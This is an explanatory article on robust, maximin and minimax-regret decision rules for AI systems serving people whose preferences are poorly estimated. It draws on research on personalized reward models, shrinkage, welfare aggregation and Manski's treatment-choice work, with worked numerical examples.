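# Robust and Maximin Decision Rules for People Whose Interests Are Poorly Estimated

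## What does it mean for a person's interests to be poorly estimated?

Robust decision rules are methods for choosing when the facts are uncertain. They compare each option under a range of plausible estimates and favor one that does tolerably well under all of them, rather than the one that looks best on a single estimate. The best known, maximin, picks the option whose worst outcome is best. These rules are particularly useful in AI systems that make one decision for many people, because such systems usually have much better information about some people than others. A developer may have thousands of ratings from one group of users and only a handful from another, for a model that must serve both.

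An interest estimate is a system's estimate of how good each available option would be for a particular person. A person is poorly known if their interest estimate is very uncertain, and well known if it has little uncertainty. Being poorly known and being badly off can each occur without the other. For example, a newcomer with no history may be thriving.

### Interest estimates and credible sets

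Suppose a care home uses a system to plan its evenings, and residents score each music evening from 0 to 100. Ines, who has just moved in, has given 3 scores, while Tomas has given 300. Both have an average score of 70. Each person's scores vary between evenings with a standard deviation of 20, so about two in three fall within 20 points of that person's long-run average.

The uncertainty in an average of *n* independent scores is the scatter divided by the square root of *n*. For Ines that is 20/√3, or 11.5 points; for Tomas it is 20/√300, or 1.15 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times that far on each side of the average, so the interval for the long-run average is about 47 to 93 for Ines and about 68 to 72 for Tomas. Tomas has given a hundred times as many answers, so his interval is a tenth as wide. Halving Ines's interval would take 12 answers in all, and halving it again would take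 48.

Each of these intervals is a simple credible set, meaning the set of descriptions of a person's interests that are plausible given the evidence, at a stated level of confidence. With two options, such as music and film, the set contains pairs of values, and Ines may prefer music in some pairs and film in others. An interval's width also depends on what the system assumes. The figures above treat the scatter of 20 as known. If the system instead estimated a scatter of 20 from Ines's three scores, her interval would grow from 23 points on each side to about 50.

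### How language models learn from preferences

Developers of language models mostly collect pairwise preferences rather than scores out of 100: a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a network that assigns each response a number, the reward. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that someone prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where *d* is A's reward minus B's. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then adjusts the language model toward responses with high rewards, while keeping it close to its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the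 choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) points out that both methods assume one reward function captures the interests of the whole population. Personalized reward models drop that assumption and add something specific to each user, such as past choices or personal weights.

### Where poor estimates come from

The simplest cause of poor estimates is too little data. In *P-GenRM* (2026), a personalized reward model predicted people's choices with 59.8% accuracy after training with one preference pair per person, 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three. A fourth pair did not help (72.5%). Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, found a similar flattening with far more data per person. They built "digital twins", language models that receive one person's earlier answers and predict new ones, for 500 participants in a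 German household survey. Accuracy rose with more information, but the gains shrank after the most informative three quarters of the questions were included.

Unusual tastes cause a different problem, because the model may be unable to represent them. If one user prefers formal answers and another prefers casual ones, a shared reward model gives both styles about the same score and satisfies neither user, as *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) notes. Personalization does not always fix this. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested LoRe, an existing method that models each user as a mixture of shared reward directions with no negative weights. On artificial users with known and often opposed tastes, LoRe with a single direction scored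 50.9%, about chance, because it could not represent someone who dislikes what another person likes. A version that allowed negative weights scored 89.0%, a gap that more answers from the same users would not have closed.

Signals can also be noisy or misleading. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that even trained annotators agree only moderately on how good a personalized response is. Independent noise of this kind averages out as answers accumulate, but the error from a misleading signal remains and can make a system wrongly confident. Eldagla and colleagues found an example in LoRe's published code, which stored preferred responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, so stray brackets and quotation marks revealed which response was preferred. Accuracy on new pairs was near 98%, but fell to about 59% once both responses had the same format.

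Finally, some questions cannot be answered by collecting more of the same data. Shirali and colleagues show that the average reward across types of people cannot be inferred from choices with no record of who made them. Suppose 60% of residents mildly prefer music to film, by a reward difference of 1.6, and 40% strongly prefer film, by 6.2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the home's anonymous choices split 50/50, and the average reward is 1.5 higher for film. If the majority instead mildly preferred film and the minority strongly preferred music, the choices would still split 50/50, but the average reward would be 1.5 higher for music. A million more anonymous choices would leave both descriptions in the credible set. Shirali and colleagues derive a partial correction that needs only pairs of choices from the same annotator.

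### Uncertainty about a person and variation within a person

What someone wants also changes from day to day, and this variation is easy to confuse with ignorance about the person. The system has estimated Tomas's average to within 2 points, yet 95% of his individual scores will fall within about 39 points of it. For Ines, the equivalent band for her next score, including the uncertainty about her average, is about 45 points on each side. The system can therefore predict her next score almost as well as his, although its estimate of his average is ten times more precise. More questions would help with Ines, but Tomas may simply want music on some evenings and quiet on others, and more questions about his average won't change that.

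Researchers can separate a model's errors from people's own inconsistency by asking people the same questions twice. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe an earlier set of digital twins, by Toubia and colleagues, that scored about 0.72 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the person's answers. That was 88% of the score people achieved when they answered the same questions again two weeks later, which implies that they matched their own earlier answers at about 0.82. By this estimate, about 0.18 of the twins' 0.28 shortfall comes from people's inconsistency, and a better model might recover the other 0.10. The split is rough because a changed answer may reflect a real change of mind as well as carelessness.

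### Shrinkage

A sensible system combines Ines's three scores with information about other residents. This pulls an estimate based on little data toward the population average, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose residents' long-run averages follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. This distribution is the prior, which the system uses to estimate a resident's long-run average before it has any of that resident's scores.

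The system weights each source in inverse proportion to its variance (squared standard deviation). The prior has variance 10² = 100, and the average of Ines's scores has variance 20²/3 = 133. Her own scores therefore get a weight of 100/(100 + 133) = 0.43, and the population average gets the remaining 0.57. Her estimate is 0.43 × 70 + 0.57 × 50 = 58.6. For Tomas, the variance of the average is only 1.33, so his own scores get a weight of 0.99 and his estimate is 69.7. The table shows the estimates for a resident whose scores keep averaging 70.

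| Answers | Weight on own answers | Estimate | 95% interval, own answers only | 95% interval with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 58.6 | ±22.6 | ±14.8 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 65.0 | ±11.3 | ±9.8 |
| 48 | 0.92 | 68.5 | ±5.7 | ±5.4 |
| 300 | 0.99 | 69.7 | ±2.3 | ±2.2 |

So a poorly known person looks average even when all the evidence about that person suggests otherwise. Across all residents with three answers, though, this reduces the typical error (root mean square) from 11.5 points to 7.6. Eldagla and colleagues saw the same benefit in real data. Fitting a personal adjustment to a new user from five preference pairs was 1.2 percentage points less accurate than treating the user as the population average.

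In this example, though, shrinkage helps only the roughly 93% of residents whose true averages lie within 18 points of the population average, and it hurts the rest. After three answers, a resident's own scores give a typical error of 11.5 points. Shrinkage cuts that error to 4.9 for a resident whose true average is 50, the population average, but raises it to 17.8 for one whose true average is 80. Credible sets have the same problem. An interval that covers the truth for 95% of residents overall covers it for more than 99% of those at the population average, but for only about 32% of those at 80. Any rule that protects people by considering everything in the credible set will therefore often miss the true interests of people who are both unusual and poorly known.

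Language models show a similar pull even with extensive personal data. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and compared its predictions with that person's answers in 19 new studies. The predictions varied less than the people's answers on 154 of 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers the same model gave with no personal information (a distance of 0.175 on a 0-to-1 scale) than to the people's own answers (0.252). No explicit prior produced this result, so the arithmetic above describes it only by analogy.

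### Combining the welfare of several people

Once a system has an estimate for each person, it has to combine them. A social welfare function does this by turning everyone's welfare under an option into one number. The simplest is the sum. Maximin across people chooses the option whose worst-off person has the highest welfare. Sums of concave functions of welfare, such as the square root or the logarithm, fall between the two, because they count an extra unit for more when it goes to someone with little welfare.

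Suppose a concert would give Ines a welfare of 2 and Tomas 9, while a film would give them 4 and 5.

| Welfare function | Concert | Film | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 11 | 9 | Concert |
| Sum of square roots | 4.41 | 4.24 | Concert |
| Sum of logarithms | 2.89 | 3.00 | Film |
| Maximin across people | 2 | 4 | Film |

A single parameter, ρ, can cover the range from maximizing the total to maximin. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to buying preference labels in *Who Should We Listen to More?*. They sum *u*^ρ/ρ over people, using the logarithm of *u* when ρ = 0. At ρ = 1 this gives the total, and they prove that for sufficiently negative ρ the best allocation is the maximin allocation, provided the maximin allocation is unique.

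All of these functions assume that welfare can be compared between people. Total welfare requires comparable units, so one more point for Ines must mean as much as one more point for Tomas. Maximin requires comparable levels to identify who is worse off. Concave sums generally require both. Choice data supply less than this. In the Bradley–Terry formula only differences matter, so adding 5 to both of Ines's numbers changes none of her predicted choices. The concert would then give her 7 and the film 9. Total welfare still favors the concert by 2, but maximin switches from the film to the concert because Tomas is now worse off than Ines at the film. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards (plus a constant) ranks options the same way for every set of rewards that fits the choices. Maximin therefore requires information about levels from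 another source.

Even the units used to measure preference strength rest on an assumption. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, more consistent choices count as stronger preferences, so a person who answers erratically because of fatigue or a confusing screen appears to hardly care about the options.

### Whom preference models predict badly

Average accuracy can hide large differences between users. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a personalized reward model on PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which people from 75 countries chose between model responses. The model's accuracy averaged 64.8% over the users in its training set, but 37.9% for the worst-predicted tenth, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of that gap is due to chance, because the worst tenth are the users with the lowest scores on a short test. If the model's true accuracy were 65%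 for every user and each user had 15 independent test pairs, chance alone would put the lowest tenth at about 43%. The result is compatible with real differences between users, but the 27-point gap greatly overstates them.

Comparisons between groups fixed in advance avoid this problem. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) adapted two datasets so that some preferences were rare. On the first, a standard reward model predicted 87.9% of the majority's choices and 56.7% of the minority's. On the second, it predicted 78.8% and 31.5%. An accuracy of 31.5% is worse than guessing, as one would expect if the model applied the majority's taste to people with the opposite taste. One personalized method raised minority accuracy on the second dataset from 31.5% to 69.7%, while another lowered it on the first from 56.7% to 34.0%. Because Zhao and colleagues created the imbalance on purpose, their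 experiment shows how the failure arises but not how common it is.

Peng and colleagues found that digital twins of real survey respondents were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) also reports the best predictions for moderates, with larger errors toward both political extremes. It found no significant difference in accuracy between men and women, and *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a study in which the difference was at most about one percentage point. Rare or extreme views therefore appear to affect accuracy more than gender does.

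It is uncertain how much individual taste there is to find. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models with no information about the user still chose correctly 70–75% of the time, because personal standards overlap with general ones such as clarity. When Eldagla and colleagues removed every personal term from their model of another large preference dataset, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, and they found no reliable benefit from personal terms on PRISM either. When they planted strong artificial preferences in PRISM, their method recovered them, raising accuracy from 54% to 83%, but it could have missed weaker preferences. With data like these, when a model predicts a user's choices badly, it is hard to tell whether that user has unusual tastes or just answers inconsistently.

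## What happens when a system acts on its best estimate of everyone?

A system that cannot tell whether someone has unusual tastes still has to make decisions that affect that person. The simplest method is the best-estimate rule, which selects the option with the highest expected total welfare. For each option, the system averages each person's possible levels of welfare, weighted by their probability given the evidence, and then adds the averages together. Statisticians call each person's average the posterior mean.

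### The case for posterior means

The best-estimate rule uses only one number per person for each option, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. If a music evening has a posterior mean of 58.6 for Ines and 69.7 for Tomas, the expected total is 128.3, however wide the two intervals are. Shrinkage has already adjusted Ines's estimate for uncertainty, and that uncertainty has no further effect on the choice.

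If the aim is total welfare and the probabilities are right, no rule does better on average than acting on the best estimate. The best-estimate rule picks the option with the highest expected total for any body of evidence, so no other rule can have a higher average across all the evidence the system might have received. A more cautious rule can still do better in particular cases, or by a standard other than total welfare.

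*Optimal Policy Choices Under Uncertainty* (Moon, 2026) applies this argument to government spending. A planner can make small changes to spending on many policies, but has only noisy estimates of their effects. An extra dollar on a policy is worth η × (benefit to recipients) − μ × (net cost to the budget), where η is the weight on the recipients' welfare and μ is the welfare lost in raising a dollar to balance the budget. The effects of small changes add up, so a planner who maximizes expected welfare can replace each unknown benefit and cost with its posterior mean. Moon shows that the planner needs no other information about the distribution of the true effects.

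Posterior means can differ greatly from raw estimates. The raw estimate of the benefit from a pair of US tax credits, the Hope and Lifetime Learners credits, was −42.82 per dollar of program cost, with a standard error of about 35. After Moon combined it with information about other policies, the estimate became 0.94 or 1.12, depending on the statistical method. The raw estimate for a Michigan college scholarship, 1.93, was much more precise and barely changed.

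These corrections can change which policies a planner should expand. Moon proves that a planner who relies on raw estimates can remain well short of the best achievable result, however many policies there are. Under suitable assumptions, a planner who uses posterior means estimated from the whole collection of policies gets close to the best result as the collection grows. In an application to 127 policies, Moon tested four versions of the spending problem. In all four, using the raw estimates led to an estimated welfare loss, while using the posterior means led to an estimated gain. The sizes of these effects are noisy, so Moon treats them as descriptive evidence.

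The argument assumes that the planner is neutral about risk and knows the welfare weights, and it also depends on the prior. *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty* (Manski 2023) cites the statistician James Berger's warning that a Bayesian analysis can satisfy every axiom of rational choice and still perform terribly if the prior is inappropriate. Even with a good prior, Moon notes, the more flexible of the two methods performs well on average across policies but not necessarily for any individual policy, much as shrinkage helped most care-home residents but not the most unusual ones.

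### Ana and Ben

Suppose a system must choose one of three options for two people. It knows Ana well but Ben poorly. Ben has usual tastes with probability 0.8 and unusual tastes with probability 0.2. The table shows each person's welfare.

| Option | Ana | Ben, if usual | Ben, if unusual | Ben, expected | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 15.4 |
| Hedge | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
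| Reverse | 7 | 1 | 9 | 2.6 | 9.6 |

Ben's expected welfare under Standard is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4, which brings the expected total to 15.4. The best-estimate rule therefore selects Standard by a wide margin. If Ben turns out to be unusual, he gets 1, whereas Reverse would have given him 9. The rule would make the same choice if Standard were certain to give Ben 7.4.

The choice also stays the same under large changes in the evidence. If *p* is the probability that Ben has usual tastes, the expected total is 9 + 8*p* for Standard and 16 − 8*p* for Reverse. Standard has the higher expected total whenever *p* is above 7/16, or about 0.44. The threshold is below one half because Ana prefers Standard to Reverse. Hedge's total is always 9 and Standard's is at least 9, so Hedge never beats Standard on this measure.

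### The same choice for many people

Suppose the system faces 1,000 such pairs, each with an Ana and a Ben, and has the same information about every Ben. Manski shows that a planner who maximizes expected total welfare gives the same treatment to everyone who looks the same to the planner, except in a tie. If a share δ of the pairs gets Reverse, the expected total per pair is 15.4 − 5.8δ, which is highest when δ is 0. All 1,000 pairs therefore get Standard, so about 800 Bens get 9 and about 200 get 1.

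Repeating the decision for the same people does not even out their outcomes, because tastes tend to last. If Ben's tastes are consistently unusual, he gets 1 every time over 100 decisions unless the system learns about him individually. His average would usually fall between 6.8 and 8.0 if his tastes were redrawn at random for each decision.

Aggregate results would not reveal the problem. The system predicts that the Bens will average 7.4, and they do. Its probabilities are also accurate, because 80% of the Bens have usual tastes. A developer would have to look at results for individuals, or for groups with different tastes, to find the 200 people who do badly under every decision.

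Switching all the pairs to Reverse would lower total welfare. The 200 unusual Bens would gain 8 each, or 1,600 in all, but the 800 usual Bens would lose 6,400 and the Anas would lose 1,000. Given what the system knows, Standard is the right choice for someone who cares only about the total. An objection to Standard has to concern how welfare is distributed or the system's failure to find out more. Finding out more has its own difficulties. In a model covered later, for example, small minorities are never asked.

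### Why concave welfare makes uncertainty matter

With a concave welfare function, such as the square root, both the average and the spread of Ben's possible outcomes affect the choice. Under Standard, the expected square root of Ben's welfare is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. A certain welfare of 6.76 would give the same value, so the uncertainty is equivalent to a loss of 0.64 from his average of 7.4.

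This calculation takes the square root of each level of welfare Ben might end up with, then averages the results. The alternative is to take the square root of his expected welfare. The table shows the sum for Ana and Ben under both methods.

| Option | Expected total | Square root first, then average | Average first, then square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.4 | 5.43 | 5.55 |
| Hedge | 9.0 | 4.18 | 4.18 |
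| Reverse | 9.6 | 4.05 | 4.26 |

Standard comes first in every column. Hedge overtakes Reverse only when the square root comes first, because Reverse would probably leave Ben with 1.

Hedge is the best option only under an extreme aversion to low welfare. In the family of functions *u*^ρ/ρ, applied to the welfare people end up with, Hedge beats Standard only when ρ is below about −1.4. At that point, an extra unit for someone with a welfare of 1 counts for about 200 times as much as an extra unit for someone with 9. Under the square root, it counts for 3 times as much. A system with moderate concern for the badly off would therefore still choose Standard, which leaves Ben with 1 if he is unusual.

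Concavity can also favor giving different options to people who look alike, as Manski shows for a planner who maximizes a concave function of average welfare. Suppose all the Bens share the same tastes, which are equally likely to be usual or unusual. The best-estimate rule gives every pair Standard, because its expected total is 13 per pair, against 12 for Reverse. The average total will then be either 17 or 9. A planner who maximizes the expected logarithm of the average total would instead give Reverse to about 30% of the pairs, which narrows the possible averages to 14.3 and 11.1.

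This splitting works because one unknown fact affects everybody. If each Ben's tastes are independent of the others', the average total over many pairs is nearly certain, so there is little risk for splitting to reduce. To protect individual Bens, the concave function has to apply to each person's welfare rather than to the average.

### Equal prospects and equal outcomes

The two methods in the table reflect different ideas of fairness under uncertainty. An ex ante approach compares people's expected welfare before anyone knows the outcome. An ex post approach evaluates how welfare is distributed in each possible outcome, then averages over the outcomes.

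Ex ante fairness gives no reason to reject Standard. Its expected welfare is 8 for Ana and 7.4 for Ben, higher for each than under either alternative, so even maximin across people, applied to expected welfare, would select it. Only an ex post approach can favor Hedge, which has lower expected welfare for both people.

Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, give an example of this conflict. In one gamble, a coin toss decides which of two people gets 9 and which gets 81. In the other, it decides who gets 25 and who gets 64. Each person expects 45 from the first gamble and 44.5 from the second. An ex post planner who ranks outcomes by the sum of square roots would still choose the second, because that sum is 13 however the coin lands, compared with 12 in the first. Mongin and Pivato also cite the legal scholars Adler and Sanchirico's observation that an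 ex post planner typically spends more on preventing risks, such as pandemics, that pose a slight threat to everyone but devastate the few they strike.

The best-known case in this debate comes from Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). Segal's *Randomization and Fairness* presents it with one kidney and two patients, each of whom has a welfare of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. Total welfare is 1 whether the kidney goes to the first patient, the second patient, or the winner of a coin toss. The best-estimate rule therefore ranks tossing the coin and giving the kidney to the first patient equally. Diamond objected that the coin toss is better because it gives the second patient a "fair shake".

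The ex ante approach can capture this judgment. The coin gives each patient an expected welfare of 0.5, so the sum of the square roots of expected welfare is 1.41, compared with 1 without the coin. An ordinary ex post approach cannot capture it, because one patient ends up with 1 and the other with 0 whether or not the coin is flipped.

*Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) traces the conflict to State Dominance, the principle that two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good however the uncertainty resolves. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, the outcome is as good as giving the kidney to the first patient, so the principle implies that tossing the coin is no better than simply giving that patient the kidney.

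Mongin and Pivato review two replies by the economist John Harsanyi, whose argument for adding up welfare was Diamond's target. Harsanyi held that a planner must obey the usual axioms of rational choice. The economist Amartya Sen answered that this assumes what is in dispute, because Diamond's case casts doubt on those axioms. Harsanyi also argued that a "great lottery of life" had already determined which patient is which, so a second lottery adds no fairness. Grant and colleagues later countered that a chance of being a different person differs from a chance of receiving a good, and that a planner need not apply the same axioms to both.

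The philosopher John Broome suggests counting the unfairness as part of the outcome. If being passed over without a chance counts as a loss of 0.1 for a patient, giving the kidney directly to the other patient yields a total of 0.9, while the coin toss still yields 1. The planner can then prefer the coin toss without giving up State Dominance. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but point out that it doesn't settle how to redescribe the outcomes, or whether a planner can do so without contradiction.

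They propose that chances can be valuable in themselves. If a 50% chance of the kidney is worth 0.6 to each of the two patients, rather than 0.5, a coin toss is worth 1.2 in total, while giving the kidney directly to one of them is worth 1. They find that few theories of risk support this result well. One widely defended family, in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the possible outcomes, does so only under quite specific assumptions about the planner and the patients.

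Several economists have tried to combine the two approaches. Mongin and Pivato describe a rule by Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler that assigns weights to each combination of person and outcome, computes the weighted average under several sets of weights, and keeps the lowest result. With one choice of weights, the direct gift scores 0.3 and the coin toss 0.4, so the coin toss ranks higher, as Diamond wanted. Giving both people a certain 0.5 scores 0.5, as does a gamble in which both get 1 or both get 0. The rule thus favors both equal chances and equal outcomes, but it is unclear how a planner should choose the weights. A later proposal by the economist Marc Fleurbaey avoids some problems of earlier compromises, but it ranks the coin toss and the direct gift equally, so Diamond's objection still applies.

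### Does Ben have a fair chance?

Ben's tastes are already fixed, so the 80% probability that he will get 9 describes the system's evidence about them, not a lottery he faces. If he is unusual, Standard is certain to give him 1, and he may know it. He would then prefer Reverse, even though Standard has the highest expected welfare for someone who looks like him.

This affects how anyone can defend the decision to him. *Good reasons for losers* (Spiekermann, 2021) distinguishes lotteries, which use randomness to promote fairness, from social risks, where randomness is just a feature of the process, and argues that the losers should be given a reason. A patient who loses the coin toss had the same chance as the winner, but an unusual Ben never had a chance of doing well under Standard. The best reason anyone can give him is that most people who looked like him benefited.

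The system could give him a real chance by tossing a coin between Standard and Reverse for each pair. Every Ben would then expect 5, whether his tastes were usual or unusual. But the expected total per pair would fall from 15.4 to 12.5, and the number of Bens who end up with 1 would rise from 200 in 1,000 to 500, including 400 with usual tastes. Manski points out that random assignment treats people equally ex ante, because they face the same probabilities, but not ex post, because they receive different things. Hedge would give every Ben the same welfare, 3, but its expected total is only 9 per pair.

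## How does optimizing against a credible set work?

Hedge does poorly on expected welfare, but it ranks first under rules that compare options by their worst plausible result. These rules differ in how they define a bad result and how much they use probabilities.

### The pessimistic maximin rule

The pessimistic maximin rule raises the lowest welfare that any person has under any plausible description of their interests. In symbols, it solves

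max over *a* [ min over *i* [ min over *u* in *C*ᵢ of *u*(*a*) ] ]

where *a* is an option, *i* is a person, *C*ᵢ is that person's credible set, and *u*(*a*) is the welfare the person would get from *a* if description *u* were correct. The calculation runs from the inside out. For each option, the system finds each person's lowest plausible welfare, then takes the lowest of these across people. The result is the option's guarantee, and the system chooses the option with the highest guarantee.

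| Option | Ana | Ben's lowest | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Hedge | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Reverse | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The rule therefore picks Hedge. The 80% probability that Ben has usual tastes affects the choice only by determining which descriptions enter his credible set. A 95% set must include both descriptions, because usual tastes account for only 80% of the probability. A 75% set could leave out unusual tastes, and the rule would then pick Standard, with a guarantee of 8. Even a small change in probability can switch the choice. If the probability of unusual tastes fell from 6% to 4%, they would drop out of the smallest 95% set, and the rule would pick Standard instead of Hedge.

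Maximin across hypotheses chooses the option whose worst outcome over the credible set is best. Pessimistic maximin combines this rule with maximin across people, but a system can also use it alone, with total welfare as the outcome. The worst totals are then 9 for Standard, 9 for Hedge and 8 for Reverse, so Standard and Hedge tie. However, Standard's total is 17 if Ben has usual tastes, while Hedge's is 9 either way. Manski notes that decision theorists generally reject an option if another is at least as good in every case and better in some, which here favors Standard over Hedge.

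### Why minimax regret chooses differently

An option's regret under a hypothesis is how far it falls short of the best option available under that hypothesis. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret across the hypotheses is smallest. With total welfare as the measure, it picks Standard.

| Option | Regret if Ben is usual | Regret if Ben is unusual | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
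| Standard | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Hedge | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Reverse | 9 | 0 | 9 |

This differs from pessimistic maximin in two ways: it measures shortfalls instead of levels, and it adds up everyone's welfare instead of using only the worst-off person's. Only the second difference matters in this example. If we measure regret in the welfare of whoever is worse off, the largest regrets are 6 for Standard, 5 for Hedge and 7 for Reverse, so minimax regret also picks Hedge.

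Measuring shortfalls matters more when one hypothesis is bad whatever the system does. Suppose music gives Ines 9 and film gives her 5 if she enjoys group events, but music gives her 2 and film gives her 3 if she dislikes them all. Maximin across hypotheses picks film, because its worst outcome is 3 and music's is 2. Minimax regret picks music, because music falls at most 1 short of the better option, while film can fall 4 short. Under maximin, the worse hypothesis determines the choice, even though the choice makes little difference if that hypothesis is true. Manski points out that the two rules agree only in special cases, particularly when the best achievable welfare is the same under every hypothesis.

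Under minimax regret, removing an option that the system would not have chosen can change its choice. When regret is measured in the welfare of whoever is worse off, the system picks Hedge from the three options. If Reverse is removed, the largest regrets become 2 for Standard and 5 for Hedge, so the system switches to Standard. The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a serious defect in 1954. Manski replies that consistency across different sets of options is not valuable in itself, and that inconsistency matters only if it reduces welfare. He notes that when minimax regret selects a single option, no other option is at least as good in every case and better in some.

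### Using sets of probabilities

The rules above ignore how likely each description is once it is in the set. A system often has partial information about these likelihoods, for example that the probability *p* of usual tastes is between 0.6 and 0.9. Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility (1989) uses this kind of information. It calculates each option's expected welfare under every probability in that range and chooses the option whose lowest expected welfare is highest.

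The expected welfare of whichever of Ana and Ben ends up worse off is 1 + 7*p* under Standard, 3 under Hedge and 7 − 6*p* under Reverse. With *p* between 0.6 and 0.9, the lowest values are 5.2, 3 and 1.6, so the rule picks Standard. It would pick Hedge only if the set included both values of *p* below 0.29 and values above 0.67. If the set includes every probability from 0 to 1, the rule gives the same guarantees as pessimistic maximin.

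The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option as *w* × (lowest value) + (1 − *w*) × (highest value), where *w* measures pessimism. If every probability is allowed, Standard scores 8 − 7*w* and Hedge scores 3, so Hedge wins only when *w* is above 0.71. If *p* is known to be between 0.6 and 0.9, Standard wins at every *w*, because its lowest value, 5.2, is higher than the highest value of either alternative. Even a rough range of probabilities can rule out the cautious option, but when the range is too wide, someone still has to choose *w*.

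### Manski's planner

Manski compares these criteria for a planner who assigns one of two treatments to each member of a large population whose members look alike. The planner can also split the population at random. The 1,000 pairs from the previous section fit this description if all the Bens share the same unknown tastes. The average total per pair is then 17 or 9 under Standard, and 8 or 16 under Reverse.

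| Criterion | Share of pairs given Reverse | Average total if usual | Average total if unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected total, with *p* = 0.8 | 0% | 17.0 | 9.0 |
| Maximin across hypotheses | 50% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Minimax regret | 44% | 13.1 | 12.1 |

Giving everyone Standard could fall short of the better treatment by up to 7 per pair, and giving everyone Reverse by up to 9. Under the minimax regret rule, the planner gives Reverse to a share 7/(7 + 9) of the pairs, which makes the regret 3.9 in both worst cases. Manski proves that with two treatments, a planner who minimizes maximum regret always splits the population if it is unclear which treatment is better. He reports that Jörg Stoye found an exception with more than two treatments.

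Maximin splits the population here only because the same fact that makes one treatment bad makes the other good. Suppose the planner knew only that Standard yields between 9 and 17 and Reverse between 8 and 16, and that both could yield their minimum at once. Maximin would then give everyone Standard, because its minimum of 9 is higher than Reverse's 8. The minimax regret share would remain 44%, because it depends on the cases where one treatment is at its best and the other at its worst.

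Splitting also produces information. If the planner treats one group after another, each split works as a randomized experiment whose results can guide the treatment of later groups. Manski's adaptive version applies minimax regret to each group in turn, using what the planner knows by then, so no group is given a worse decision for the benefit of the next.

Manski does not claim that one criterion is always right. The statistician Abraham Wald defended maximin as reasonable when no prior probabilities exist or the decision maker does not know them. Manski mostly uses regret, because it measures how much a planner's ignorance could reduce welfare. In a study of public infrastructure spending, he assumed that a planner knew the result of current spending and that further spending would raise wages with diminishing returns. A wide range of spending levels could be justified, depending on whether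 the planner used expected welfare, maximin, minimax regret or a Hurwicz rule.

### How evidence becomes a credible set

The simplest credible sets are intervals like the ones calculated earlier for Ines's and Tomas's music scores. If Ines and Tomas were the only residents, the guarantee for music would be 47, the lower end of Ines's interval.

Even if 95% intervals are accurate, about 50 people in a population of 1,000 will lie outside theirs, including about 25 below. If the errors are independent, it is practically impossible for all 1,000 to lie inside. To contain everyone with 95% probability, each interval would have to extend about 4.05 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. Tomas's interval would widen to about 65 to 75, and Ines's would run from 23 to beyond the top of the scale. The guarantee for music would drop from 47 to 23 without any new evidence about Ines.

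A system can also build a set by eliminating descriptions that conflict with a person's answers. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for attitudes to risk by adapting an older technique from marketing research. That technique starts with a region containing every combination of weights a person might place on a product's features. The system finds the region's center and longest axis, then asks the person to choose between two products that suit opposite ends of that axis. The answer cuts off part of the region, and the process repeats. In the adapted version, the person chooses between a gamble and a certain outcome.

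For example, suppose Ines might value music and company each at anywhere from 0 to 10. If she prefers a music broadcast in her room to a quiet tea with other residents, the system eliminates every combination in which company is worth more than music. This cuts the region in half, but the separate ranges are still 0 to 10, so a system that stored only those ranges would lose this information.

The older technique, in its basic form, assumes that people answer without error, so a single careless answer could permanently eliminate the true description. Zhang and colleagues also warn that maximin across hypotheses can be too cautious when the remaining set is large. To address this, they take the center of the set as the main estimate and use adjustable weights to limit how far the worst case can stray from it.

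More data of the same kind may not shrink the set to a point, as with the care home's anonymous choices. Manski found the same problem when he studied what can be learned from people's working hours about how they value income and leisure. When he assumed only that people want more of both, he often couldn't even tell from their current choices whether they would work more or less under a new tax. Stronger assumptions narrow the set, but they may be wrong. A set can also include disagreement about values. In a study of climate policy, Manski and colleagues combined six climate models with seven discount rates, partly because people disagree about how much weight to give future generations.

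### Separate intervals and coupled sets

The shape of a credible set can matter as much as its size. If each unknown has its own interval, all of them can take their worst values at once, whereas a coupled set restricts which values can occur together.

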